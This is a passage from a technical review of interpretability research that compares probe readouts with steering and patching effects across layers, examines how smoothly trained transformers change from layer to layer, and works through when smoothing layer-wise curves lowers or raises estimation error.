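The 26-fold figure comes from dividing the first row by the third, so it compares four pushes with one. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than number, because moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 makes the effect seven times as large. But this move accounts for only a quarter of the total increase of 0.528, and the rest came with the three additional layers. The intervals for both single-layer effects also include zero, and the difference between the effects is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat their errors as independent. The layer-by-layer sweep is better evidence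 because it used 100 generated texts for each emotion, strength and layer. Joy rose by 0.194 when the push was at layer 18, and hardly at all when it was at any of the first six or last three layers.

To explain the result, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find when the emotion word enters the model's top 50 candidates. The median was layer 23. They infer that steering works best after the emotion is well encoded but before the model commits to a word, and they propose the formula

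effect(ℓ) ∝ max(0, a(ℓ) − θ) × max(0, ℓ_last − ℓ − τ)

where a(ℓ) is probe accuracy and ℓ_last is the last layer. The first factor requires the information to be present, and the second requires enough layers to remain. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model, which gives them two adjustable numbers to predict one peak. The formula matched Qwen exactly and missed Phi-4 by one layer, which is weak support given this freedom. It missed MiniCPM by nine.

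The peaks also come in the opposite order in MiniCPM, where probing works best at an earlier layer than steering. Its steering peak may not be meaningful, since steering at four layers together raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that steering works best in the same band of relative depth, 0.48 to 0.74, in all three models. Three layers picked at random would all fall within a band that narrow about 17% of the time.

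### Speech recognisers and sentence structure

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, looked for a practical benefit from steering in speech recognisers, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They pushed the states of recordings from a higher-error group towards those of a lower-error group, one layer at a time, and counted the word errors.

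For sex and gender in the Whisper model, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at state 9 of 25, and the benefit of steering peaked at state 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at states 13 and 12. But no intervention that Bourrel and colleagues reran in full cut the error rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. With effects this small, the ranking of layers by benefit is partly noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The Whisper result is therefore weak evidence that probe accuracy does not predict where steering helps. Noise does not explain the HuBERT correlation as easily, although two curves that change gradually with depth can also correlate by chance.

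A failed intervention in Wav2Vec2 is more informative than either correlation. Steering male speakers' recordings towards female ones raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%. By the last layer the shift had vanished, and the word error rate had risen slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. Someone who checked only that probe would have concluded that the intervention worked.

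*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models know who does what in a sentence. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. On questions about sentences of the second type, the small model Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose the right person 25% of the time, while a probe on its states was 90% accurate. Lu and colleagues then steered the model along the probe's direction on the 18 sentences of this type that it got wrong, but no answer changed at any strength.

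They then tried *patching*, the method Lincroft and colleagues used to turn "Rome" into "Paris". They replaced the states at three words with those from another sentence, and subtracted the rate at which a deliberately wrong sentence had the same effect. This worked, and the effect was largest (0.37) at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. The 14-billion-parameter version also had a ten-layer gap. In two models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), the peaks were at most two layers apart.

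The sweep in each model began at the probe's best layer, so it could not have found an earlier causal peak. The benchmark has only 48 sentences, half of them of the "promised" type. Lu and colleagues also tested the probe on verbs it had not seen, to check whether it had simply learned which verbs go with which person. Its accuracy fell only from 96% to 94% in the 14-billion-parameter model, but it fell sharply on the "promised" type in the six smaller models. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B Instruct may therefore have been detecting the verb rather than the relationship, which would help explain why steering along its direction failed.

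### Where readouts and interventions agree

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and refine all positions over many passes. Two of their models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same 12-layer architecture and training data but different training objectives. Zhou and colleagues steered both towards positive and negative sentiment and measured the swing in the share of positive texts:

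| Layers | MDLM, probe accuracy | MDLM, steering swing | SEDD, probe accuracy | SEDD, steering swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 points | 78.6–81.3% | 38.8 points |
| 8 to 10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 points | 81.8–82.4% | 90.8 points |

In SEDD, the later layers were better for both probing and steering, but in MDLM they were slightly better for probing and worse for steering. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines whether the layers that are better for probing are also better for steering, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that. MDLM's probe accuracy is also nearly the same across these layers. With 2,000 source texts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the probe results give little reason to prefer any of them.

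Zhou and colleagues suggest that early pushes work better in MDLM because more layers remain to amplify them. This common explanation cannot be the whole one, because early pushes in SEDD have exactly as many layers after them, yet later pushes there had more than twice the effect.

More evidence of agreement comes from Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They projected the states of examples with and without a behaviour onto the steering direction and computed

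d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½ (var₊ + var₋))

which measures how well the two groups separate. Across five behaviours and three models, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best gave 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110. So a cheap readout can shorten the search considerably. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes this as a common use of probes: they shortlist layers, and interventions then test them.

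However, Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found steering less effective outside that range. The layers Billa found perfectly readable but unsteerable were early ones, the kind this range excludes. Hundia and colleagues also compared d′ with a full search rather than with a layer picked at random from the same range, which might have done fairly well.

In Billa's own study, the logit lens, scored by how often it ranks the correct answer first, tracks the effect of steering much better than the trained probe does. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering, depending on the type of question. The score and the effect both rise with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer number. Steering at the layer with the highest score gave at least 99.7% of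 the best possible effect for four of the five question types, but only 0.1% for the fifth, geography.

The tuned lens, which matches the model's final predictions better, picked the best layer only for geography. For the other four question types, steering at the layers it picked gave between −2% and 88% of the best effect. Billa attributes this to the added vector reaching the output through the model's own unembedding, which the logit lens uses unchanged and the tuned lens corrects. Part of the agreement between the logit lens and steering follows from the method, since Billa measured steering by the probability of the next token. For two question types, the steering direction also came from only three or four examples of the target answer. Still, the study shows that a readout can predict causal effects if it resembles the path from the state to the output.

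### A causal profile is also an estimate

Defenders of readouts can reply that an intervention does not measure use directly either. The approximate effect of a push can be written as

α ‖v(ℓ)‖ ‖g(ℓ)‖ cos θ(ℓ)

where θ(ℓ) is the angle between the direction and the gradient. The product is small if the push is small, if the later layers are insensitive, or if the direction is wrong. A dip in a causal profile could come from any of these.

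The size of the push is hard to hold constant across layers because the states differ in length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore recommends reporting it as a fraction of the state's length, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering almost stopped working at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, and the proposed cause is that the states there are much longer. Wang and colleagues scaled their pushes to the state's length, but their best layer in Qwen still moved from 18 to 20 when they raised the strength from 8% to 12%.

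Researchers estimate a separate direction at each layer from a limited set of prompts, so each direction has sampling error. If the error in v(ℓ) is as long as v(ℓ) and at right angles to both v(ℓ) and g(ℓ), a push of fixed length along the estimated direction has only 1/√2, or 71%, of its proper effect. If the error is larger at some layers than at others, the profile dips where the estimate is worst, even if the model relies on the information equally at every layer. Lu and colleagues found that steering did nothing in a model where patching had a clear effect, which shows how much the choice of intervention matters.

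The position of the intervention also matters. *Line of Sight* (2025) studies a model that answers questions about images. Erasing the states at the image positions was catastrophic in early layers but hardly affected the coherence of the answers after layer 12. The information had probably moved to other positions by then, so the late result does not mean that the model had stopped using it.

Finding no effect is weak evidence unless the experiment could have detected one. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines whether a model uses demographic identity to predict survey answers. Patching one to three attention heads at layer 11 changed nothing, but those heads could not have accounted for even 2% of the prediction error. Patching all 32 heads shifted the predictions in the right direction in 59% of trials for one combination of age and political party, but this result was marginal and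 did not survive correction for the number of tests. A real effect can also fade in later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer disappeared within a few layers, but it lasted to the output when steering covered a range of layers.

Finally, a causal profile can depend on a readout. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies when a model begins to act on its impression of how expert its conversation partner is. The effect of a patch at layer ℓ is

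E(ℓ) = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

where p_source and p_target are a probe's confidence for the two original conversations, and p_patched is its confidence after the patch. The study takes the precautions that a readout curve would need, including intervals from resampled conversation pairs and random pushes of the same length as a control. It also drops the 20% of cases where the denominator is too close to zero. But the probe reads the last layer's state rather than the model's reply, so E(ℓ) shows that a change reached the end of the network without showing that it altered what the model wrote.

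## Whether trained transformers change smoothly from layer to layer

The arguments for smoothing and for fitting steps rest on opposite assumptions about how trained models change from layer to layer. Experiments can test these assumptions, but "smooth with depth" can describe the weights, the states or the readouts. The weights are smooth if neighbouring layers apply nearly the same function. A path of states is smooth if each layer moves the state a short distance in about the same direction as the previous layer did. A readout is smooth if its curve has no sudden rises or falls.

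A transformer's weights, states and readouts can differ in how smoothly they change from layer to layer. Suppose a state moves along a straight line in 20 equal steps, and "Paris" overtakes "Rome" in the logit lens halfway. Ignoring normalisation, the log-odds between the two words change evenly, but a readout that records only the top-ranked word changes at a single layer. The state can also turn sharply without affecting the log-odds, if the turn is orthogonal to the difference between the two words' unembedding rows. Layers with identical weights can still change the state unevenly. If every layer multiplies a small difference between two states by 1.5, the difference grows 58-fold over ten layers, and more than half of that growth comes in the last two.

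### What happens as networks get deeper

Most of the theory concerns the weights of residual networks, the image-recognition models that popularised adding each layer's output to its input. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, write one layer as

h(k+1) = h(k) + δ(k) σ(A(k) h(k) + b(k))

Training sets the matrix A(k), the offset b(k) and the step size δ(k). The activation function σ is nonlinear and acts on each number separately. The theory is about what the path of states looks like as the number of layers L grows without limit.

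Whether the path is smooth depends on how the layers' updates add up. If they all point in roughly the same direction, each must shrink in proportion to 1/L to keep the total change the same size as the number of layers, L, grows. If their directions are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about √L times the length of one update, so each must shrink in proportion to 1/√L. In a 36-layer network, one step is then about 3% of the total distance in the first case and 17% in the second. The first case leads to an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and a smooth path, while the second leads to a stochastic differential equation (SDE), whose path is continuous but jagged at every scale, like a random walk seen from far away. The second-difference penalty suits such a path poorly because a random walk has no slope that persists from one layer to the next.

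Comparisons between residual networks and ODEs usually assume that δ shrinks like 1/L and that the weights approach a smooth function of relative depth. Cohen and colleagues checked this by training networks of up to 10,321 layers. They found three patterns, none of which matched the assumption:

| Network | Trained weights over depth | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh activation | Smooth | An ODE |
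| Fully connected, ReLU activation | A smooth trend plus noise | An SDE |
| Convolutional, ReLU activation | A few large weights, however deep the network | Neither |

With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the weights followed a smooth curve over depth even though the training objective didn't reward this. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it has a kink at zero. With ReLU, the weights jumped around their trend like the steps of a random walk. When Cohen and colleagues removed these jumps and kept only the trend, the tanh networks worked as well as before, but the training loss of the ReLU networks rose about tenfold. The ReLU networks had therefore learned the jumps and depended on them. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) gives full proofs for the two differential equations, but the proofs require a smooth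 activation function, so the stochastic result applies to ReLU only by analogy.

A residual network that starts as a discretized ODE can remain one during training. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for networks with a factor of 1/L in front of each layer's update, where L is the number of layers, a smooth activation function, and initial weights that vary smoothly with depth. The weights of neighbouring layers then differ by at most K/L throughout training, where K does not depend on L. Intuitively, neighbouring layers with nearly the same weights receive nearly the same states and gradients, so training changes them in nearly the same way. The proven bound on K grows exponentially with training time, but the differences measured in the paper grew much more slowly.

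They also trained image classifiers that broke some of these conditions. Some networks started with the same random weights in every layer, and others with independent ones:

| Activation function | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (a smooth version of ReLU) | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
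| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Marion and colleagues judged smoothness by looking at plots of the weights. Smooth weights are possible, but the GELU network that had them was the least accurate of the four.

Language models generally use smooth activation functions, but their layers start with independent random weights and have no factor of 1/L. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them. A limit is also weak evidence about a single model with 32 layers, so answering the question requires measurements on trained transformers.

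### Straighter paths after training

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied 38 language models and measured how straight a state's path through the layers is. Let u(ℓ) be the direction of the step at layer ℓ, rescaled to length one. Then

line-shape score = L / ‖u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)‖

A straight path scores 1, and more winding paths score higher. The average score was 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones. In Pythia-12B, the path became straighter during training at early, middle and late layers.

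A score of 4.25 is still far from straight. If all the steps were at right angles to each other, their sum would have length √L and the score would be √L, which for a 40-layer model is 6.3, close to the untrained average. More generally, if the average cosine between two different steps is c, then

score² = L / (1 + (L − 1) c)

For 40 layers and a score of 4.25, c is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. Training thus gives the steps a common drift, but a typical pair is still almost perpendicular. The score doesn't measure whether neighbouring steps are better aligned than distant ones. Sarfati and colleagues found straight trajectories in untrained rather than trained GPT-2, so the effect of training on straightness may depend on the model or the measure.

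The score ignores the length of the steps, which differs between trained and untrained models. In trained models, each layer multiplies the length of the state by about the same factor, so the state grows roughly exponentially with depth and later steps are longer. In untrained models, the steps are about equally long.

Aubry and colleagues also compared the functions that different layers apply, using the Jacobian of each layer's update. The Jacobian's main directions are those along which the layer responds most strongly to a small change in its input. In trained models, the main directions of one layer were close to those of other layers, whereas in untrained models they were unrelated. This alignment grew during training in three Pythia models. Across base models, it accounted for 72% of the variation in benchmark scores, although better training could have produced both the alignment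 and the scores. The result agrees with Kayal and Dashti's finding that one matrix predicts the next state fairly well throughout the middle layers. Both results suggest that neighbouring layers perform related computations, but neither sets a limit on how much a single layer can change a particular readout.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) reports a different regularity. Yoo predicted each layer's update at a token from that token's own state alone. For each state, Yoo found the most similar states in the data, fitted a simple map from their values at one layer to their values at the next, and applied that map to the original state. The predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real one, so most of what a layer does looks like an operation on each token separately.

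Yoo fitted new maps at every layer, and the maps for layers 10 and 11 could be completely different, so how well they predict the updates is not evidence of smoothness over depth. The part of each update that the maps miss is more relevant. Yoo replaced the real state with the predicted one and ran the rest of the model. The output tended to change more where the prediction was worse, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT-2. This is partly expected, because a worse prediction disturbs the state more. Still, Yoo's results show how a path of states could look regular overall while a small, irregular part of each update changes the model's output.

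### An answer that appears in one layer

The clearest evidence of a jump comes from *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026). Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions with only 62 possible answers between them, so many questions shared an answer. For example, "Argentina" is the answer to "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" and to questions about certain towns and films. At every layer, Rana recorded the state at the last position of the prompt and averaged the states of all questions to which the model gave the same answer, producing an *answer centroid*. Rana then used questions about other people, places and films to count how often a state was closer to the centroid of the model's own answer than to that of any other answer of the same kind, such as another country.

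| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Share one layer before | Share at the jump | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

When the answers were shuffled among questions, the share was only 6% to 8%. A classifier given only the question's spelling reached 11% to 18%. The states before the jump therefore already contain some information about the answer, but this information doesn't increase as the jump approaches.

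The centroids also represent more than the type of question or the answer's name. In Llama-3.1-8B, 90% of the way through the layers, centroids from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the answers to other types of question 91% of the time. The share was 94% after the directions that the model uses to write the answers' names were removed.

For a single question, this readout is all or nothing, so it could make a gradual movement look like a sudden switch. That is a less convincing explanation for a jump in the share of all questions, because the share would rise gradually if questions crossed the boundary at different layers. A rise of 39 points in one layer means that at least 39% of the questions switched to the correct centroid at that layer. But Rana also rescaled the states separately at each layer, to stop a few very large coordinates from dominating the distances,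 and this could affect all questions at once.

Rana therefore used a second measure, *tightness*, on the original states:

T = (mean squared distance of the centroids from their common centre) / (mean squared distance of the states from their own centroid)

Tightness doesn't depend on which centroid is nearest, so it has no threshold. It rose 16- to 25-fold between its lowest and highest values. On a logarithmic scale, 16% to 32% of this rise happened in the two steps into and out of the layer with the jump, compared with the 5% to 13% expected from an even rise. The jump is therefore real, but it is much less pronounced in tightness than in the share. Tightness grew by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 over those two steps, then kept rising more slowly for about ten layers. Rana contrasts this with earlier work on trained classifiers, which show no such jump because their classes separate by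 a roughly constant factor per layer.

The nearest-centroid count also hides differences among wrong answers. Some are near misses, in which the model answers an open question wrongly but picks the right option in multiple choice. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of first or second by distance for near misses, compared with fourth to eighth for other wrong answers. The state therefore contains graded information about the alternatives even at the layer where the answer appears.

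The state at the last position can jump at one layer even if the model worked out the answer gradually. Rana suggests, without having tested it, that the answer reaches the last position only at that layer. The model could have built it up at an earlier position, such as the person's name, before attention moved it. This would also fit the finding that moving a state to another answer's centroid works only from the jump onwards.

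The size of the jump also depends on the kind of answer. It was 41 to 52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages, but only 7 to 19 points for sports. Sports had at most ten possible answers, all to one type of question, so the reason for the smaller jump is unclear. The jump also occurs at different depths, from 47% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B to 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging the four models by relative depth would therefore produce a gradual rise over about a quarter of the network, even though the jump in each model is one layer wide.

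### Jumps at the last layer

Many models also change abruptly just before the output. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the state. If θ(ℓ) is the angle between the states before and after layer ℓ, their measure is

Ψ(ℓ) = (1 − cos θ(ℓ)) / 2

The jump rate at the last layer is the increase in Ψ from the previous layer, multiplied by 100. It was between 4.6 and 22 in seven of eight open models. In the eighth it was 0.5, but a jump of about 12 came one layer earlier. One of the eight models, a version of Llama whose developers had trained every layer to predict the next token, still had a jump.

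In a 30-layer model that Shibata and colleagues trained, Ψ corresponds to a turn of about 23 degrees at layer 16, 13 degrees at layer 27, 18 degrees at layer 29 and 32 degrees at layer 30. The turn at layer 30 is more than twice as large as the one at layer 27, but the turn at layer 16 isn't small either. A path with turns of this size is a poor match for a solver that takes short steps.

The jumps grow during training. In Pythia-1B, the jump rate rose from 1.0 a fifth of the way through training to 11.2 at the end, and in Pythia-12B it rose from 1.1 to 10.0. Two OLMo models showed the same trend. Shibata and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model on the same amount of text, and the copy with ten times as many weight updates had a jump rate of 7.2, compared with 1.9 for the other. Together with the results on straightness, this means training can make most of a path more regular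 while making its end less so, as it does in Pythia-12B.

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to track the probabilities of words that people had suggested as endings for 3,085 sentences. These probabilities changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last in GPT-2 small and RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, but rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia-160M. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think the most likely reason is the geometry of Pythia's embeddings. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Pythia uses separate matrices.

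The gradual rise in Pythia-160M is compatible with the last-layer jumps in Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B. The two larger models are at least six times the size of the smallest, and one study measured readouts while the other measured states. Both results could hold in one model, because a turn in the state's direction changes the logit-lens readout only if it changes the relative scores of words. A smooth logit-lens curve therefore doesn't establish that the states changed smoothly.

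### Three bands of layers

The previous results concern a single jump, but some researchers divide the whole network into stages. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to words at different layers. The layers fell into three bands: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle band, and a short band at the end. Within each band, the geometric relationships between the words' directions were similar from layer to layer.

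Several other measures changed at about the same places. In the first band, the lens's scores were spread almost at random over the vocabulary, and its top word stayed the same from one token to the next no more often than chance. In the middle band, a few words stood out and persisted across tokens. In the last band, the lens mainly showed the next token. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the bands as input processing, a "workspace" for concepts, and preparation of the output. They place the boundaries at about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

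They give two warnings about this picture. First, reading only some of the layers exaggerates how sharp the boundaries are. If a transition takes four layers and the researcher reads every fifth, it can fall entirely between two readings and look like a jump. In some models, the transitions were more gradual or the bands contained smaller ones. Second, all these measures come from the Jacobian lens, so if the lens fails in early layers, they could show a boundary where it starts to work. The R-lens picks up some concepts many layers earlier, which suggests that this is a serious possibility.

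Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a measurement that does not use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

e(m) = (1 − m) e_B + m e_A

They varied m from 0 (all country B) to 1 (all country A), using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured how far the state had moved from its pure-B value towards its pure-A value. If h(m) is the state for mixture m, this share is

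[h(m) − h(0)] · [h(1) − h(0)] / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

By construction, the share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers, it was roughly proportional to the mixture, so a state from a mixture with 30% of country A lay about 30% of the way from B to A. From about 38% of depth, the state stayed near one end until m reached a threshold, then moved quickly to the other. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, individual prompts in the middle and late layers mostly favoured one country or the other.

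This is good evidence that something changes near the first boundary whether or not anyone applies the lens. It is weaker evidence that the change is sudden over depth, because many small changes across layers can also make the state switch sharply as the mixture varies. For example, if each layer multiplied the state's distance from the midpoint by 1.2, up to the limits at either end, then after 15 layers a change in m of only about 0.07 would move the state from one end to the other. But such a process should keep sharpening the response in later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues found the switch about equally sharp from 38% of depth onwards. The experiment therefore supports a transition that is largely complete by that depth, but it doesn't show how many layers the transition takes.

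### Training a model to be smoother

Although standard training doesn't reward smoothness over depth, developers can encourage it. Meng, Sugolov and Papyan (2026), in *Gradient Smoothing*, average the weight updates of neighbouring layers during training. If u(ℓ) is the update that the optimiser proposes for layer ℓ, the layer instead receives

(1 − s) u(ℓ) + (s/2) [u(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ+1)]

with s typically 0.1 or 0.2. With s = 0.1, this shrinks the part of the update that alternates in sign from layer to layer by 20%, and a wave that takes 12 layers to complete by only about 1%. It is a mild smoother over depth, but it acts on what the layers learn instead of on a curve that someone plots afterwards.

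The method improved results in several kinds of model. Two language models with 1.4 and 2.4 billion parameters learned faster. After reinforcement learning, a small reasoning model averaged 57.6% on mathematics problems with the best of three smoothing settings and 55.5% without smoothing. An image classifier improved from 74.6% to 75.6%. In this classifier, stronger smoothing also made the layers' updates to the state point in more similar directions and made the state's path straighter. Meng and colleagues did not report these measurements for the language models. They warn that too much smoothing may remove information that individual layers need.

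A weak preference for smoothness can help even if a strong one does harm. Meng and colleagues got these gains by only nudging ordinary training towards similar updates. Marion and colleagues imposed smoothness more strongly, by starting all layers with the same weights and scaling every update by 1/L, and their networks were less accurate.

Another approach is to penalise the path of the states. Kan, Li and Osher, in *OT-Transformer*, treat a stack of transformer blocks as the rule for a continuous process, dh/dt = F(h, t), and add a penalty proportional to

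∫ ‖F(h(t), t)‖² dt

The penalty integrates the squared speed of the state, so it favours many small steps over one jump, as squared differences do in curve fitting. Kan and colleagues show that without the penalty, the training problem has infinitely many solutions that fit the data equally well, including some where the state zigzags and some where it jumps to its destination at once and stays there. The penalty made training more stable and improved results on images, three-dimensional shapes and text classification. Their proof concerns a continuous-time model, but it shows that a good fit to the data does not imply a smooth path. The regularities in ordinary transformers must therefore come from something other than the fit to the data, such as the architecture or the way the optimiser searches.

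Shibata and colleagues penalised the last-layer jumps by adding a weighted sum of Ψ(ℓ) over all layers to the training loss, with the largest weights near the output. Penalising only the last layer had moved the jump to the layer before. With the full penalty, the jump disappeared in models of three sizes, and the average score on nine language tasks rose slightly, from 60.2 to 60.8 in the largest model. In that model, the turn at the last layer fell from about 32 degrees to 5, while most earlier layers turned the state a little more than before. The large turn at the last layer is therefore a result of ordinary training, and models can work without it.

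Such training differs from smoothing a readout because it changes the model. If the penalised model's curve has no jump at the last layer, the curve accurately describes the model's states. Smoothing the ordinary model's curve would give a similar picture, but that model's last layer would still turn the state by 32 degrees. Models with the same architecture can thus differ in smoothness, so a penalty weight that suits one model's curves may not suit another's. Smoothing the weights of a finished model is even riskier, as the tenfold rise in loss in the ReLU networks showed, because the remaining layers have learned to work with the irregularities.

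## When smoothing lowers the error and when it raises it

In trained models, a readout changes gradually across some layers and jumps at others, so smoothing can lower the error in one part of the curve and raise it in another. Whether it lowers the overall error depends on the size of the jumps, the number of prompts and how strongly errors are correlated across layers.

### A five-layer average across a jump

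In this example, a 32-layer model has a true readout of 0.32 up to layer 14 and 0.71 from layer 15 on. Rana measured these values on either side of the jump in Llama-3.1-8B. The real curve then climbed to 0.94, so the flat upper level is a simplification. A researcher estimates the readout at each layer from n questions, then replaces each estimate with the average of the estimates at that layer and the two layers on each side. For now, the example assumes that the curve continues beyond both ends at the same level and with the same noise, so every layer has a full five-layer window.

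At layer 14, the window covers layers 12 to 16. Three of the true values are 0.32 and two are 0.71, so the average is centred on

(3 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.71) / 5 = 0.476

which is 0.156 too high. At layer 13, only one of the five values comes from beyond the jump, and the bias is 0.078. Layers 15 and 16 are too low by the same amounts. Everywhere else the window lies on one side of the jump, so there is no bias.

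The variance of a raw share p is p(1 − p)/n, which at layer 14 is 0.00218 for n = 100. If the errors at different layers are independent, the variance of the average is the sum of five such terms divided by 25, or about a fifth of the raw value. The mean squared error at layer 14 is then

0.156² + 0.00043 = 0.0248

about 11 times the raw error.

| Layers | Squared error, raw | Bias after smoothing | Squared error, smoothed | Ratio |
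|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| 13 | 0.0022 | +0.078 | 0.0065 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 0.0022 | +0.156 | 0.0248 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 0.0021 | −0.156 | 0.0248 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 0.0021 | −0.078 | 0.0065 | 3.2 |
| 17 to 32 | 0.0021 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |

Smoothing improves 28 of the 32 layers, yet the total squared error rises from 0.068 to 0.074. To find the break-even point, let H be the height of the jump, L the number of layers and v the average of p(1 − p), here 0.211. Smoothing removes four fifths of the total variance, Lv/n, and adds a squared bias of 2(0.156² + 0.078²) = 0.061, which is (2/5)H². It therefore lowers the total if

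(4/5) Lv/n > (2/5) H², or n < 2Lv / H²

With these numbers, smoothing lowers the total error only up to about 89 questions. With 1,000 questions, the smoothed curve has nine times the total error of the raw one. The limit is higher for a smaller jump because it depends on the square of H. If the jump were 0.10, smoothing would help up to about 1,350 questions.

The total error may also be the wrong thing to minimise. Someone who wants to know at which layer the answer appears cares most about layers 13 to 16, the four where smoothing raises the error.

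### When the layers share their errors

The limit of 89 assumes independent errors, which would require different questions at every layer. Suppose instead that the researcher uses the same questions throughout, and that the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ. The average of m layers then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

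where σ² is the variance at one layer. For m = 5 and ρ = 0.8 this is 0.84σ², so smoothing removes only 16% of the variance instead of 80%. The bias is the same as before. The condition becomes

n < 2Lv(1 − ρ) / H²

and the limit falls to about 18 questions. If the correlation fades with distance (0.8 between neighbours, 0.64 two layers apart, and so on), the variance falls to 0.72σ² and the limit is about 31.

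Widening the window cannot reduce the variance below ρσ², the part that all the layers share. *Smoothing data with correlated errors* shows more generally that when the errors vary continuously along the curve, adding points cannot reduce the variance of any linear smoother below some positive bound.

Cai and Yuan (2011), in *Optimal estimation of the mean function based on discretely sampled functional data*, studied how well anyone can estimate the average of n smooth random curves from noisy readings at m points on each. When all the curves have their readings at the same points, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to

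m^(−2r) + 1/n

where r is the number of derivatives the curves have. The term in m is the error from filling in the curve between the points, which hardly concerns layers because the model has no states between them. The plain average at each point, joined up by interpolation, already achieves this rate. In a simulation with 50 curves of ten points each, the best possible amount of smoothing reduced the error only slightly. Cai and Yuan also warn that anyone who smooths each curve before averaging should smooth very lightly.

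Their conclusion reverses when each curve is measured at its own random points and has few readings. Smoothing is then necessary, and the achievable error is lower than with shared points. This could matter for causal profiles, because an intervention needs a separate run for each layer, whereas one forward pass gives readouts at every layer. A researcher who can make only a few runs per prompt could choose the layers at random for each prompt. Most pairs of layers would then have few prompts in common, so their errors would be nearly independent and smoothing could remove more of the error. However, differences between layers would be less precise, because the layers would share little error that cancels on subtraction.

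### Choosing the penalty by hiding layers

Nobody smoothing a real curve knows the true one, so the choice of λ has to come from the data. *Cross-validation* hides one layer, predicts its value from the others, and repeats this for every layer. The best λ is the one with the smallest average prediction error. *Generalised cross-validation* (GCV), which Craven and Wahba proposed in 1979, approximates that average from a single fit:

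GCV(λ) = (1/L) Σ [y(ℓ) − f̂(ℓ)]² / (1 − tr(S)/L)²

Here S is the matrix that turns the raw values into the estimates, and its trace tr(S) is the effective degrees of freedom. A flexible fit has a small numerator because it follows the data closely, but it also has a small denominator, which raises its score.

To see what the denominator is for, consider the expected misfit at one layer, which Carmack, Spence and Schucany (2011), in *Generalized Correlated Cross-Validation (GCCV)*, write as

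E[(f̂ − y)²] = E[(f̂ − f)²] + σ² − 2 Cov(f̂, y)

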